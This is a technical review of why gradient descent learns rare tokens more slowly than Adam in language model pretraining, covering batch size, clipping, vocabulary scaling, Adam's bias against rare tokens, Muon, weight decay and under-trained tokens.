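Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 sequences. Every run used the same amount of text, so a rare token appeared about equally often in each, but the smallest batches allowed 16 times as many steps as the largest. They tuned the step size and the momentum, which is the weight an optimizer gives to past gradients. With the largest batches, SGD did worse than Adam on every frequency group and fell furthest behind on rare tokens. When the batches were smallest, SGD roughly matched Adam and fell no further behind on rare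 tokens than on others. In a longer run with a billion-parameter model and batches of 16 sequences, SGD finished ahead of Adam.

These results are consistent with the full-batch experiments. SGD can learn rare tokens from the exposures that ordinary text provides, but only if those exposures are spread over many steps. It does badly with big batches, which developers of large models prefer because many processors can share the work.

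Small batches also weaken the advantage of sign descent. If a rare token is missing from a batch, the gradient pushes its score down very slightly, and sign descent turns this into a full-sized step in the wrong direction. In the model of Yadav and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 tokens, but a lower loss at 32,768. Fifty exposures were enough in the quadratic only because every step used the exact frequencies.

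Adam does not remove the effect of token frequency. Srećković and colleagues found that both optimizers made faster progress on frequent tokens at both batch sizes they examined. Kar attributes a remaining bias against rare tokens to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

### The role of large steps

In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) start their explanation with the size of the updates. They measured the effective learning rate, the number that multiplies a parameter's smoothed gradient. For SGD this is the chosen learning rate, η. For Adam it is η divided by the running estimate of the gradient's size. In a 130-million-parameter model, the best η was 0.5 for SGD and 0.003 for Adam, but gradients in language models are so small that Adam's effective rates were mostly between 100 and 10,000. By the end of training, Adam's parameters had moved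 nearly 40 times as far from their starting values as SGD's.

SGD diverged when Glentis and colleagues raised its step size further, and they identified two causes. Gradients in whole layers sometimes spiked, especially early in training. In the output layer, which has a separate set of parameters for each token, the gradients for common tokens were far larger than those for rare ones. They addressed both problems with clipping, which scales down any value above a set limit. They clipped each layer's update and each token's gradient in the output layer, with one limit for the updates and another for the gradients. With only one kind of clipping, training still diverged at a step size of 5. With both, SGD was stable at step sizes of 100 to 300 and performed nearly as well as Adam. The table shows the loss on held-out text.

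| Parameters | Adam | SGD | SGD with clipping and large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 |
| 350 million | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 |
| 7 billion | 2.21 | 3.48 | 2.26 |

For the largest model, SGD's loss went from 57% above Adam's to 2.3% above it. The 57% gap is probably larger than it has to be, because Glentis and colleagues kept SGD's momentum at the standard value of 0.9. Srećković and colleagues got their best results with a momentum of 0.98 and used a simpler form of clipping throughout.

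This explanation is largely compatible with the one based on token frequency, and Glentis and colleagues call it complementary. In the quadratic, the most common token prevents gradient descent from taking steps large enough for the rare ones. The same constraint appears in the output layer of a real model. Clipping restrains the common tokens, which allows a larger step size, so everything else moves faster. For 98% of training, fewer than 100 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary exceeded the clipping limit.

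The two accounts differ in how much they attribute to frequency. Spikes in whole layers have no obvious connection with rare tokens, but SGD could not take large steps until clipping controlled those spikes too. Glentis and colleagues did not report how much the larger steps improved the loss on rare tokens. That loss must have improved considerably, because rare tokens make up too much of the text for SGD's overall loss to come so close to Adam's otherwise.

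### Other causes of Adam's lead

Uneven frequencies don't always slow gradient descent down, and Kunstner and colleagues never claimed that they were the only reason for Adam's lead. They built a counterexample with heavy-tailed labels in which the inputs were nearly at right angles to one another, so learning one example had almost no effect on the rest, and gradient descent learned common and rare labels equally fast. Common labels normally have an advantage because their many examples push the same parameters in the same direction. Examples in text do overlap in this way, and rare tokens lagged even when Kunstner and colleagues trained only the last layer of a transformer.

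In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tuned both optimizers carefully and found further exceptions. On the human genome, which has a vocabulary of only five symbols, nearly all about equally common, SGD's final loss was about 11% higher than Adam's. On ImageNet21K, whose 19,167 labels do have a heavy tail, a vision transformer reached a loss about 12% lower with SGD than with Adam. They also repeated the heavy-tailed ImageNet experiment with a vision transformer, and Adam's lead shrank by about 93% after they updated the network's design and added clipping.

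The genome result shows that Adam can outperform gradient descent even without rare tokens, but it does not contradict the finding that gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly. The image results challenge that finding more, because they show that network design and the training recipe can matter more than a heavy tail of rare labels. However, Zhang and colleagues compared total losses, not separate losses for common and rare labels.

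For text, their experiments still suggest that much of the gap between SGD and Adam comes from the parts of the model where token frequency matters most directly. They trained a small language model with SGD but used Adam for selected layers. Using Adam for the output layer alone closed 69% of the gap. Using it for the input embeddings, which also have separate parameters for each token, closed 33%. Using it for the normalization layers, whose parameters all tokens share, closed about 11%.

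## How the difficulty grows with the number of distinct tokens

A larger vocabulary adds mostly rare tokens, which take gradient descent the most steps to learn. Kunstner and Bach calculated how quickly the number of steps grows with the vocabulary size d. Their model is simple enough to solve exactly but, unlike the weighted quadratic, it learns which token follows which.

### A table of next-token probabilities

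The linear bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Its parameters form a table with d rows and d columns, where d is the number of distinct tokens. The model represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of d numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table picks out one row, which is the prediction. The loss is half the squared distance between that row and the one-hot vector of the token that came next, averaged over the text.

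The best value for each entry is a simple proportion. In the row for "New" and the column for "York", it is the share of occurrences of "New" that "York" follows. A program could fill in the table by counting, as Kunstner and Bach acknowledge, but the table is useful because we can follow gradient descent on it exactly. Let π_i be the frequency of token i, and let π_{j|i} be the share of its occurrences that token j follows. If every entry starts at 0, the remaining error in the entry for i and j after t steps is

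$$(1-\eta\pi_i)^t\,\pi_{j|i}.$$

The learning speed depends only on the frequency of the current token i, because a row receives a gradient only when its token occurs. The model learns to predict "York" and "Zealand" equally fast after "New", and learns more slowly to predict anything that follows a rare word. The softmax model of Yadav and colleagues ignores context, so its learning speed depends on the frequency of the predicted token instead.

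No entry affects any other, so the loss splits into separate terms. In the language of optimization, the eigenvalues of the problem (the curvatures of the loss along its independent directions) are the token frequencies, each repeated d times. Kunstner and Bach then assume that token frequencies fall as 1/k^α, and that the shares within each row, once sorted, fall in the same way. Every row then starts with the same squared error, and the terms combine into one per token. With η at 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common token, the fraction of the removable loss that remains after t steps is

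$$r(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \pi_k\left(1-\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_1}\right)^{2t}.$$

Each token's share of the initial loss equals its share of the text, and its contribution to the loss then shrinks at its own rate.

### How many steps gradient descent needs

Under Zipf's law, with α = 1, the ratio π_k/π₁ is 1/k, so the term for the token at rank k has fallen by about two thirds after k/2 steps. After t steps, then, gradient descent has mostly dealt with the tokens ranked above 2t and has hardly started on those far below. The remaining error is roughly the share of the text that the unlearned tokens make up. Each tenfold range of ranks holds an equal share, so this is about 1 − log(2t)/log d. Setting it equal to a target ε gives

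$$t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

With 32,000 distinct tokens, halving the error takes about 90 steps. Each further reduction by a tenth of the original error multiplies the number of steps by 2.8, so reducing the error to 10% of its original value takes about 5,700 steps.

Sign descent moves every entry by η per step, however rare the row's token is. To reach the largest entries within T steps, η has to be about π₁/T. An entry that reaches its best value then steps back and forth across it, which Kunstner and Bach approximate as a constant error of η/2. Each row has d entries, and nearly all of them have tiny best values, so these small errors add up. Keeping their total below a fraction ε of the original loss requires about

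$$T \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{1.64\,\varepsilon}}$$

steps, where 1.64 is the sum of 1/k² over all ranks. The step size depends on T, so the developer has to decide the length of training in advance.

The table gives the growth in the number of steps for other exponents, leaving out constants.

| Exponent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/2 | $d^{\alpha}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/(2-4\alpha)}$ |
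| 1/2 < α < 1 | $d^{\alpha}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $(d/\varepsilon)^{1/2}$ |
| α = 1 | $d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$ | $(d/\varepsilon)^{1/2}$ |
| α > 1 | $(1/\varepsilon)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ | $(d/\varepsilon)^{1/2}$ |

For 32,000 tokens and an error of 10%, d^(1−ε) is about 11,000 and the square root of d is about 180. Kunstner and Bach make this kind of comparison, without the constants, when they describe the gain from sign descent as a hundredfold at common vocabulary sizes. With the constants included, the formulas give about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 220 for sign descent, so the gain at this error is about 26-fold. Even this somewhat overstates the gain, because the formula for gradient descent is exact only for an infinitely large vocabulary. Evaluating the sum directly for 32,000 tokens gives about 3,750 steps for gradient descent.

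Sign descent has no advantage when a rough solution is enough. At ε = 1/2, both methods need a number of steps proportional to the square root of d, and for larger ε gradient descent scales better.

All these results measure training in steps, and every step uses all the data. The rarest token needs more steps in a larger vocabulary because it is rarer, but under gradient descent it does not need more exposures.

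### Why an exponent of 1 is the worst case

Gradient descent does badly only if rare tokens are much rarer than common ones and also make up much of the text. Both conditions hold at α = 1, where the formula (without constants) gives 11,000 steps to reach an error of 10% with 32,000 tokens. A smaller exponent brings the frequencies closer together. At α = 1/2 the most common token is only 180 times as frequent as the rarest, and the formula gives about 410 steps. With a larger exponent, such as α = 2, rare tokens make up so little of the text that gradient descent can remove 90% of the loss without learning them. The formula then gives 100 steps, whether the vocabulary has a thousand tokens or a million.

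Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of about 0.94 for tokens in real text. Because these are below 1, the number of steps grows as d^0.94, which is still nearly proportional to the vocabulary size.

Whether sign descent is the better choice depends on the exponent. Above an exponent of 1, it still needs more steps as the vocabulary grows, while gradient descent does not. *Softsign* (2026) varied the exponent in a softmax model that learns only how common each token is. When frequencies were nearly uniform, SGD-like updates were good enough and sign updates added little, but sign updates became more useful as frequencies grew more uneven.

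This is compatible with the good scores that He and colleagues found for tokenizers whose output fits Zipf's law. They compared ways to divide up the same data, whereas Kunstner and Bach compare how hard it is to train on different distributions.

### A check on real text, and the limits of the model

Kunstner and Bach built tokenizers with 1,000, 3,612, 10,000 and 31,622 tokens for OpenWebText and counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurred in the whole collection. They put these counts into exact formulas for the loss, so they didn't have to run thousands of steps on tables with up to a billion entries. The number of steps grew with d about as predicted for both methods. They fitted the constant in front of each prediction to the data, so this tests the growth rate, not the absolute number of steps.

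Standard convergence theory would have failed to predict much of this behaviour. Its general-purpose bounds guarantee almost no progress for gradient descent on the same problem until the number of steps approaches d, but gradient descent can halve the error in a number of steps proportional to the square root of d.

The model is still much simpler than a language model. It is linear, uses squared loss, predicts each token from only the previous one, and trains on exact frequencies instead of sampled batches. The analysis also replaces Adam with sign descent and omits momentum, which might dampen the oscillations. Kunstner and Bach say they see no obvious way to extend their analysis to the loss that language models use, because the solution under that loss has no closed form.

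Yadav and colleagues remove the restriction to squared loss, at the price of ignoring context altogether. In their softmax model, gradient descent needs a number of steps of at least the order of

$$\frac{d^{\,1-A\varepsilon}\log d}{\eta}$$

for some constant A and any sufficiently small ε. Here ε is the remaining excess loss itself, not a fraction of the starting loss. Sign descent needs about (log d)²/ε steps, ignoring smaller factors. Its dependence on vocabulary size is so weak because scores work on a logarithmic scale. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens under Zipf's law, the correct scores of the commonest and rarest tokens differ by only about 10.

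Sampling weakens this guarantee. With batches, the proof requires at least 64 d log d/ε² tokens per step, or about 2 billion for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an ε of 0.1. Batches that large are sufficient but not necessary, and sign descent beat SGD with far smaller ones in the paper's experiments. Ignoring logarithms, the bound implies that a vocabulary ten times as large needs about ten times as much text for the same guarantee, so the amount of data needed may grow with d even where the number of steps hardly does.

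### What a larger vocabulary does in practice

A larger vocabulary also changes what the tokens are and how many of them a text contains, so these results don't by themselves show that developers should keep vocabularies small. Kim measured the combined effect by training models with four vocabulary sizes on the same 40 billion characters of FineWeb-Edu. Each model had 85 million parameters, not counting those for individual tokens. Kim used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, so the slowness of plain gradient descent was not the main obstacle. Losses are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

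| Vocabulary | Average loss on the 2,500 commonest words | Overall loss | Compressed size of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 4.074 | 3.179 | 23.5% |
| 49,000 | 4.031 | 3.163 | 22.8% |
| 98,000 | 4.001 | 3.147 | 22.4% |
| 196,000 | 3.977 | 3.136 | 22.2% |

The average loss on common words is higher than the overall loss, apparently because it weights all 2,500 words equally, regardless of frequency. Both losses fell steadily as the vocabulary grew, but the loss on rare words rose.

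The overall loss can fall while the loss on rare words rises, because common words make up about three quarters of the text. If the loss on each common word drops by 0.1 nats, the overall loss drops by 0.075. If rare words make up one word in a thousand, a rise of 2 nats on each of them adds back only 0.002.

Rare words probably suffer because a larger vocabulary may give a surname, for example, its own token instead of splitting it into common pieces. The new token's parameters then learn mainly from the surname's few occurrences. The gain on common words is harder to explain, because nearly all of them were already single tokens at a vocabulary size of 24,000. Kim attributes it to the text being simpler once tokenized. The last column of the table estimates this simplicity as the size the text would be, relative to the original, if a program encoded each token using only its frequency.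 Larger vocabularies make the text more compact, though most of the improvement comes before the vocabulary reaches 98,000.

Kim also argues that models benefit from uneven token frequencies. The parameters for frequent tokens normally grow to a larger norm (overall size) than those for rare tokens. Forcing every token's parameters to have the same norm raised both the loss on common words and the overall loss. This result is suggestive, but the constraint also makes the model less flexible, which could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to frequency.

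A larger vocabulary helped at all five step sizes that Kim tried, on OpenWebText as well as FineWeb-Edu, and in models that used the same parameters for reading and predicting each token. It did not help when the total model size was held roughly constant, because the extra vocabulary entries left fewer parameters for the rest of the network. A model with a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens and 124 million total parameters had a loss of 3.56, compared with 3.18 for one with 24,000 tokens and 122 million parameters.

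How much rare words matter also depends on the task. Earlier research on machine translation found that more uneven token frequencies made translations worse. Kim suggests that this is because the usual translation score drops sharply when even a few rare words are wrong, while common benchmarks for English models consist mostly of words that are frequent in the training data.

### Choosing the size of a vocabulary

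A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to weigh these effects against the computation that the vocabulary itself requires. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models with vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens and found that the loss first fell and then rose as the vocabulary grew. Their formula for the length of tokenized text shows why the gains run out. A thousand characters take about 418 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,000, 253 with 32,000 and 228 with 216,000. Early additions to the vocabulary therefore save a lot of computation, which can go towards training on more text, while later ones save little and add parameters that the limited data cannot train properly.

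The best vocabulary size increased with the amount of computation. Tao and colleagues estimated that the number of parameters devoted to the vocabulary should grow as the number of other parameters to the power 0.83. By this rule, Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, should have had at least 216,000. In a test with 3-billion-parameter models, raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens with the same amount of computation improved the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 29.1 to 32.0.

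Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, separated the input vocabulary from the output vocabulary and enlarged only the input one, adding entries for sequences of several tokens. Training loss fell by about the same amount each time the input vocabulary grew by a given factor, and their models matched ordinary ones twice the size. In the linear bigram model, gradient descent is slow because of rare input tokens, so difficulty in that model is a poor guide to whether rare input entries are worth having in a real one.

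*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Tao and colleagues. The study started with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and disabled 75% or 90% of it, which forced the tokenizer to use shorter, more frequent tokens. The model kept its full-sized vocabulary layers, so the compute they required stayed the same. The table shows the lowest loss at four computing budgets, in bits per byte of text.

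| Arithmetic operations in training | 90% disabled | 75% disabled | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0819 | 1.0709 | 1.0635 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.9554 | 0.9502 | 0.9461 |
| 10²¹ | 0.8665 | 0.8658 | 0.8659 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.8466 | 0.8469 | 0.8479 |

The full vocabulary was clearly better at the smallest budget and marginally worse at the largest. Limisiewicz and colleagues rely mainly on a curve fitted to all the budgets, not on that last small difference. On the curve, the best average token length gets shorter as computation increases. They suspect that shorter tokens help because the model performs more computation on the same passage. This also makes the finished model more expensive to run.

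They give three reasons for the disagreement. First, when Tao and colleagues enlarged a vocabulary, the layers that handle it needed more computation, which penalized large vocabularies most in small models. Second, ordinary tokenizers cover only a narrow range of token lengths. Third, Tao and colleagues tested every model on passages with the same number of tokens, so models with longer tokens had more preceding text to use. Kim used a context of 2,048 tokens at every vocabulary size, which may have given the larger vocabularies a small advantage too.

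The first reason probably matters most, and it means that the two groups answered different questions. The rule of Tao and colleagues includes the computation used by the vocabulary layers, which is substantial for small models. Limisiewicz and colleagues largely remove it, which is closer to how very large models behave, since those layers are a small part of their total computation. But their largest compute budget was still modest. Training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens took about 40 times as much computation. Neither group reported separate losses for rare and common words, so their results do not show whether the models predicted rare words better or worse at the best vocabulary size.

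A vocabulary can grow by adding common phrases instead of rarer words. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding, does this by allowing merges across spaces late in the process, so a phrase such as "by the way" can become a single entry. Kim calculates that SuperBPE encodes text more compactly than ordinary byte-pair encoding with the same 200,000 entries, and cites average benchmark scores of up to 43.8 for SuperBPE and 39.8 for the ordinary method. In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, though, SuperBPE had a higher loss than the full ordinary vocabulary at every budget, so better benchmark scores do not always come with better prediction of text.

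## What current training methods still cost the rarest tokens

Adam needs far fewer steps than gradient descent to learn rare tokens, but it may leave them with too little probability. Kar proved this in September 2026 for a simplified version of Adam. Longer training does not remove the error, because it is in the probability that training finally reaches.

### How Adam underestimates a rare token

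A rare token's score gets many small pushes down and a few large pushes up. Suppose a token appears once every 100 steps and the model gives it the right probability. The push up is then 99 times as large as each of the 99 pushes down. Gradient descent adds the pushes, so they cancel and the probability stays right.

Adam divides each push by a running estimate, which it computes from an average of squared gradients. A setting called β₂ determines how slowly old gradients fade from that average. With β₂ = 0.95 the average covers roughly the last 20 steps, and with β₂ = 0.999 roughly the last 1,000. When a rare token appears, the estimate jumps, so Adam divides the upward push by a large number. The estimate then shrinks while the token is absent, so Adam divides the downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.

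With β₂ = 0.95 and no momentum, the push up in the example raises the score by about 4.5 times the step size η, and the 99 pushes down together lower it by about 20 times η. The probability therefore falls, which weakens the pushes down relative to the push up, until the two balance at about a fifth of the true frequency.

Kar calculated this balance point for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and for a token that appears at regular intervals. It depends on

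$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{\pi B},$$

where π is the token's frequency and B is the batch size in tokens. For a rare token, 1/(πB) is the average number of steps between appearances, and 1/(1 − β₂) is roughly the number of steps that the average covers. So κ is the length of the gap relative to the length of the average. When the gap is many steps long, the probability settles at this fraction of the true frequency:

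$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\left(e^{\kappa/2}-1\right)}.$$

The formula follows from how fast Adam's average of squared gradients shrinks. After a fraction s of the gap, this average has fallen by a factor of e^(κs). Adam divides by the square root of the average, so the downward pushes have grown by a factor of e^(κs/2). The mean of this growth factor over the whole gap is 2(e^(κ/2) − 1)/κ, and the probability has to fall by the same factor to restore the balance.

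The table gives the result for β₂ = 0.95, with the token frequencies to which each κ corresponds at two batch sizes.

| κ | Steps between appearances | Probability, as a share of true frequency | Frequency, batches of 4,096 | Frequency, batches of 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 77% | 12 per million | 12 per billion |
| 2 | 40 | 58% | 6 per million | 6 per billion |
| 5 | 100 | 22% | 2.4 per million | 2.5 per billion |
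| 10 | 200 | 3.4% | 1.2 per million | 1.2 per billion |

The step size η does not appear in the formula, so reducing it does not correct the final value. Developers normally reduce η late in training to remove leftover errors, but here a smaller η only slows the approach to the wrong value. Sign descent is worse because it has no balance point for rare tokens. If a token appears in fewer than half of the batches, its score keeps drifting down at a constant rate, however low its probability already is.

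### Random gaps and a small language model

In Kar's simulation of a single token that appeared at regular intervals, the probability settled within 1% of the predicted value, and adding momentum changed it by at most about 6%. Real tokens appear irregularly, and with random gaps the prediction remained fairly accurate for κ below 1 but greatly understated the bias for κ of 2 or more. The downward pushes keep growing during a gap, so one very long gap lowers the score more than several short ones of the same total length.

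Kar then trained a model that ignores context and learns only the frequencies of 5,000 tokens. Each run started from the correct frequencies, so any lasting error came from the optimizer. Under both RMSProp and Adam, tokens with κ above 1 ended up with too little probability. With RMSProp and β₂ = 0.99, tokens near κ = 5 typically fell to about 3% of their true frequency, whereas the formula gives 22%. Tokens with κ between 0.2 and 1 ended up with slightly too much probability.

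When κ was above 1, it also no longer determined the bias by itself. Near κ = 7.5, one combination of β₂ and batch size reduced tokens to about 0.9% of their true frequency, and another reduced them to about 0.2%.

The theory predicts no such bias for SGD or for two variants of Adam. AMSGrad divides by the largest estimate so far, and Coupled Adam uses one estimate for the whole vocabulary. All three kept the rare tokens within about 5% of their true frequencies on average.

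The last test used a small language model that predicts each token from the one before it. Kar generated 520,000 training pairs from known probabilities, which made it possible to calculate the excess loss exactly. The table shows how much probability the model gave to tokens that appeared less than once per 20 training batches on average.

| Optimizer | Probability of rare tokens, as a share of their frequency | Excess loss (nats) |
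|---|---|---|
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam with weight decay, β₂ = 0.95 | 11% | 0.183 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 84% | 0.124 |
| SGD | 80% | 0.094 |

Raising Adam's β₂ to 0.999 almost eliminated the bias. Kar attributes SGD's 20% shortfall to unfinished training, since SGD's balance point is unbiased. The methods with a strong bias also had the highest excess loss, but the bias can't account for all of it, because Adam with β₂ = 0.999 had almost no bias and still had a 69% higher excess loss than SGD. Kar did not measure how much of the excess came from rare tokens.

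### How far the bias reaches

The number of tokens the bias affects depends on batch size. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for every token with a frequency below 1.2 in 100,000. In the example vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, these are the tokens ranked below about 7,200, which make up 86% of the entries and 17% of the text.

With 4 million tokens per batch, the threshold drops to about 1.2 in 100 million, and the rarest token in the example is 140 times as common. So in pretraining with large batches, the bias should matter only for tokens far rarer than Zipf's law would predict, though real vocabularies do contain some.

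Kar expects a larger effect in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, often with small batches. Nobody has yet measured the bias in a large language model. If it matters there, developers could easily remedy it with a higher β₂, larger batches, or one of the unbiased methods for the output layer.

### Muon and rare facts

Training with Adam may also cause the rest of the network to learn rare material unevenly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* by comparing Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer.

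Most of a transformer's parameters form matrices, and Adam scales the update to each number in a matrix separately. Muon instead works on the whole matrix, splitting the gradient into perpendicular directions of different strengths and taking a step of the same size along each. Wang and colleagues think of a matrix as a store of facts. Each fact links an input direction, which might represent "the United Nations headquarters is located in", to an output direction, which might represent "New York City". Frequent facts contribute stronger components to the gradient than rare facts do, and Muon evens out these strengths.

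To find out where Muon helps, the researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. A transformer's attention layers pass information between positions in the text. Their query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and their value and output matrices determine what to pass along. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately. The table shows the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps.

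| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so size does not explain the difference. Earlier research had found that models store facts mainly in the value, output and feed-forward matrices, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. A second network design and a model with 700 million parameters gave similar results. But these are average losses, which do not show whether the improvement came from rare material.

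In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about invented people, such as where someone was born or which company employed them. According to their appendix, there were 32,768 people. The most common person had 196,608 training questions, and the 16,384 rarest had six each. The number of questions about the person ranked k was roughly proportional to 1/k, as under Zipf's law.

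With every optimizer, the model soon answered questions about the most common people almost perfectly. On the rare people, SGD did badly, Adam did better, and Muon did better still, with faster and more even progress across the whole range. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave strong gains on the rare people, but using it only for the query and key matrices gave little gain. The rare items were facts about people, not rare vocabulary entries. Since every model trained on the same mix of questions, those trained with Muon seem to learn more from each exposure to a rare fact.

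Their theorem is about a single matrix that stores K facts, some frequent and some rare. It assumes that the directions for different facts are exactly perpendicular. Training consists of one step, large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of at least 1 − ε. The theorem gives limits on how low the probability of the worst-learned fact can be after that step.

With Muon, the worst-learned fact has a probability of at least

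$$1-\varepsilon\left(1+O\!\left(\frac{\log K}{K}\right)\right),$$

so for large K all the facts are almost equally well learned. Wang and colleagues extend this result to many steps.

With gradient descent, the lowest probability the model gives to any correct answer falls towards zero as the number of possible answers, K, grows. If a fifth of the facts make up four fifths of the data, it falls roughly as 1/K^0.94, which is hardly better than picking an answer at random.

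They analysed sign descent in place of Adam, and the result depends on how the network represents the facts. If each fact uses its own coordinates, sign descent learns the facts as evenly as Muon does. If the facts share coordinates in certain ways, the worst probability can fall as 1/K^0.3. That exponent does not depend on how uneven the frequencies are, so the theorem proves that sign descent can learn facts unevenly, but not that the rare facts are always learned worst.

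The assumption of perpendicular directions is also restrictive, because it requires at least as many dimensions as facts. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for 3,000 facts were close to perpendicular on average, but a real model has to store many more facts than it has dimensions.

Muon would not remove the bias that Kar describes, because Adam still trains the input embeddings and the output layer in the standard version, which Wang and colleagues used.

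### Weight decay

Developers often train language models with AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam. On every step, weight decay shrinks each parameter by a small fraction, the learning rate η times a coefficient λ. Frequent gradient updates counteract this shrinkage for common tokens, but a rare token's parameters can shrink for many steps between appearances.

A token's input embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token when the model reads it. With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the embedding shrinks by half after about 23,000 steps without the token. If the token appears every 20 steps, the shrinkage between appearances is negligible, but if it appears every 100,000 steps, the embedding shrinks by 95%.

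In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) measured how weight decay affects rare tokens. They trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW with different amounts of weight decay. They calculated both the ordinary average loss and a balanced loss, in which every vocabulary entry counts equally.

| λ | Average loss | Balanced loss |
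|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising the weight decay coefficient λ from 0 to 1 increased the average loss by a third and the balanced loss by almost 150%. The loss on the most frequent tokens hardly changed. Strong decay also widened the gap in learning speed between rare and common tokens. A developer who monitored only the average loss could easily miss most of the damage.

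At λ = 0.1, a common setting for language models, the average loss rose by only 2% and the balanced loss by only 6%. The experiment was also far from normal pretraining, because the smaller dataset had 25,000 reviews and the models went through it about 26 times. The losses in the table are for the training text, which the models had nearly memorized, so they do not show how well the models would predict rare tokens in new text.

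Pinto and colleagues also analyze a simplified theoretical model in which the best solution ignores any token that occurs fewer than a certain number of times. This cut-off rises with weight decay. However, unlike training with AdamW, the model lets each passage's internal representation take any value and adds a penalty on large representations to the one on large parameters.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test at pretraining scale. In Kar's small language model, weight decay of 0.1 reduced the bias against rare tokens, raising their predicted probability from 7% to 11% of their true frequency. It also reduced the excess loss. Weight decay may help because it pulls all parameters towards zero, including those that Adam has pushed too far down.

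The effect also depends on how developers apply weight decay. Land and Bartolo found that some models were trained with no weight decay on their embeddings, some with it only for tokens in the current batch, and others with it for the whole vocabulary. They suspected that this choice affects how badly models handle rare tokens, but knew of no systematic comparison in recent language models.

### Vocabulary entries that models barely learn

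Under-trained tokens are the extreme case of rare tokens. Many of them result from a mismatch between the tokenizer's sample and the training data, and a single document can cause that mismatch. Land and Bartolo traced several long entries in StarCoder2's vocabulary to one file that repeated a string of dummy Latin to illustrate long variable names in Java. Other entries came from a list of solutions to a Wordle game.

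Developers also create such tokens by accident when they prepare text differently for the tokenizer and the model. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 emoji tokens that their tokenizer never produces from ordinary text.

Reusing another model's tokenizer increases the risk of under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, has 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, while GPT-2 Medium has 49. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the model's own training data, has only 10. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but different training data, and has more than 170.

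Land and Bartolo detect these tokens from the model's parameters, without needing the training data. They use two signs:

- A token's input embedding gets no gradient while the token is absent. With weight decay, the embedding of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero, so an unusually small embedding suggests that the token is under-trained.
- The output layer's parameters for a token get a gradient on every step. If the token is never the right answer, every push is downward. All unused tokens therefore drift in a similar direction, and Land and Bartolo look for tokens whose parameters point the same way as those of entries known to be unused.

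They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens. For each one, they gave the model repetitive prompts that would lead it to repeat a normal token, and confirmed the token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the signs correlated closely with how often each token had occurred. Testing OLMo's whole vocabulary found 191 under-trained tokens, compared with 175 when testing only the top 2%.

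| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |

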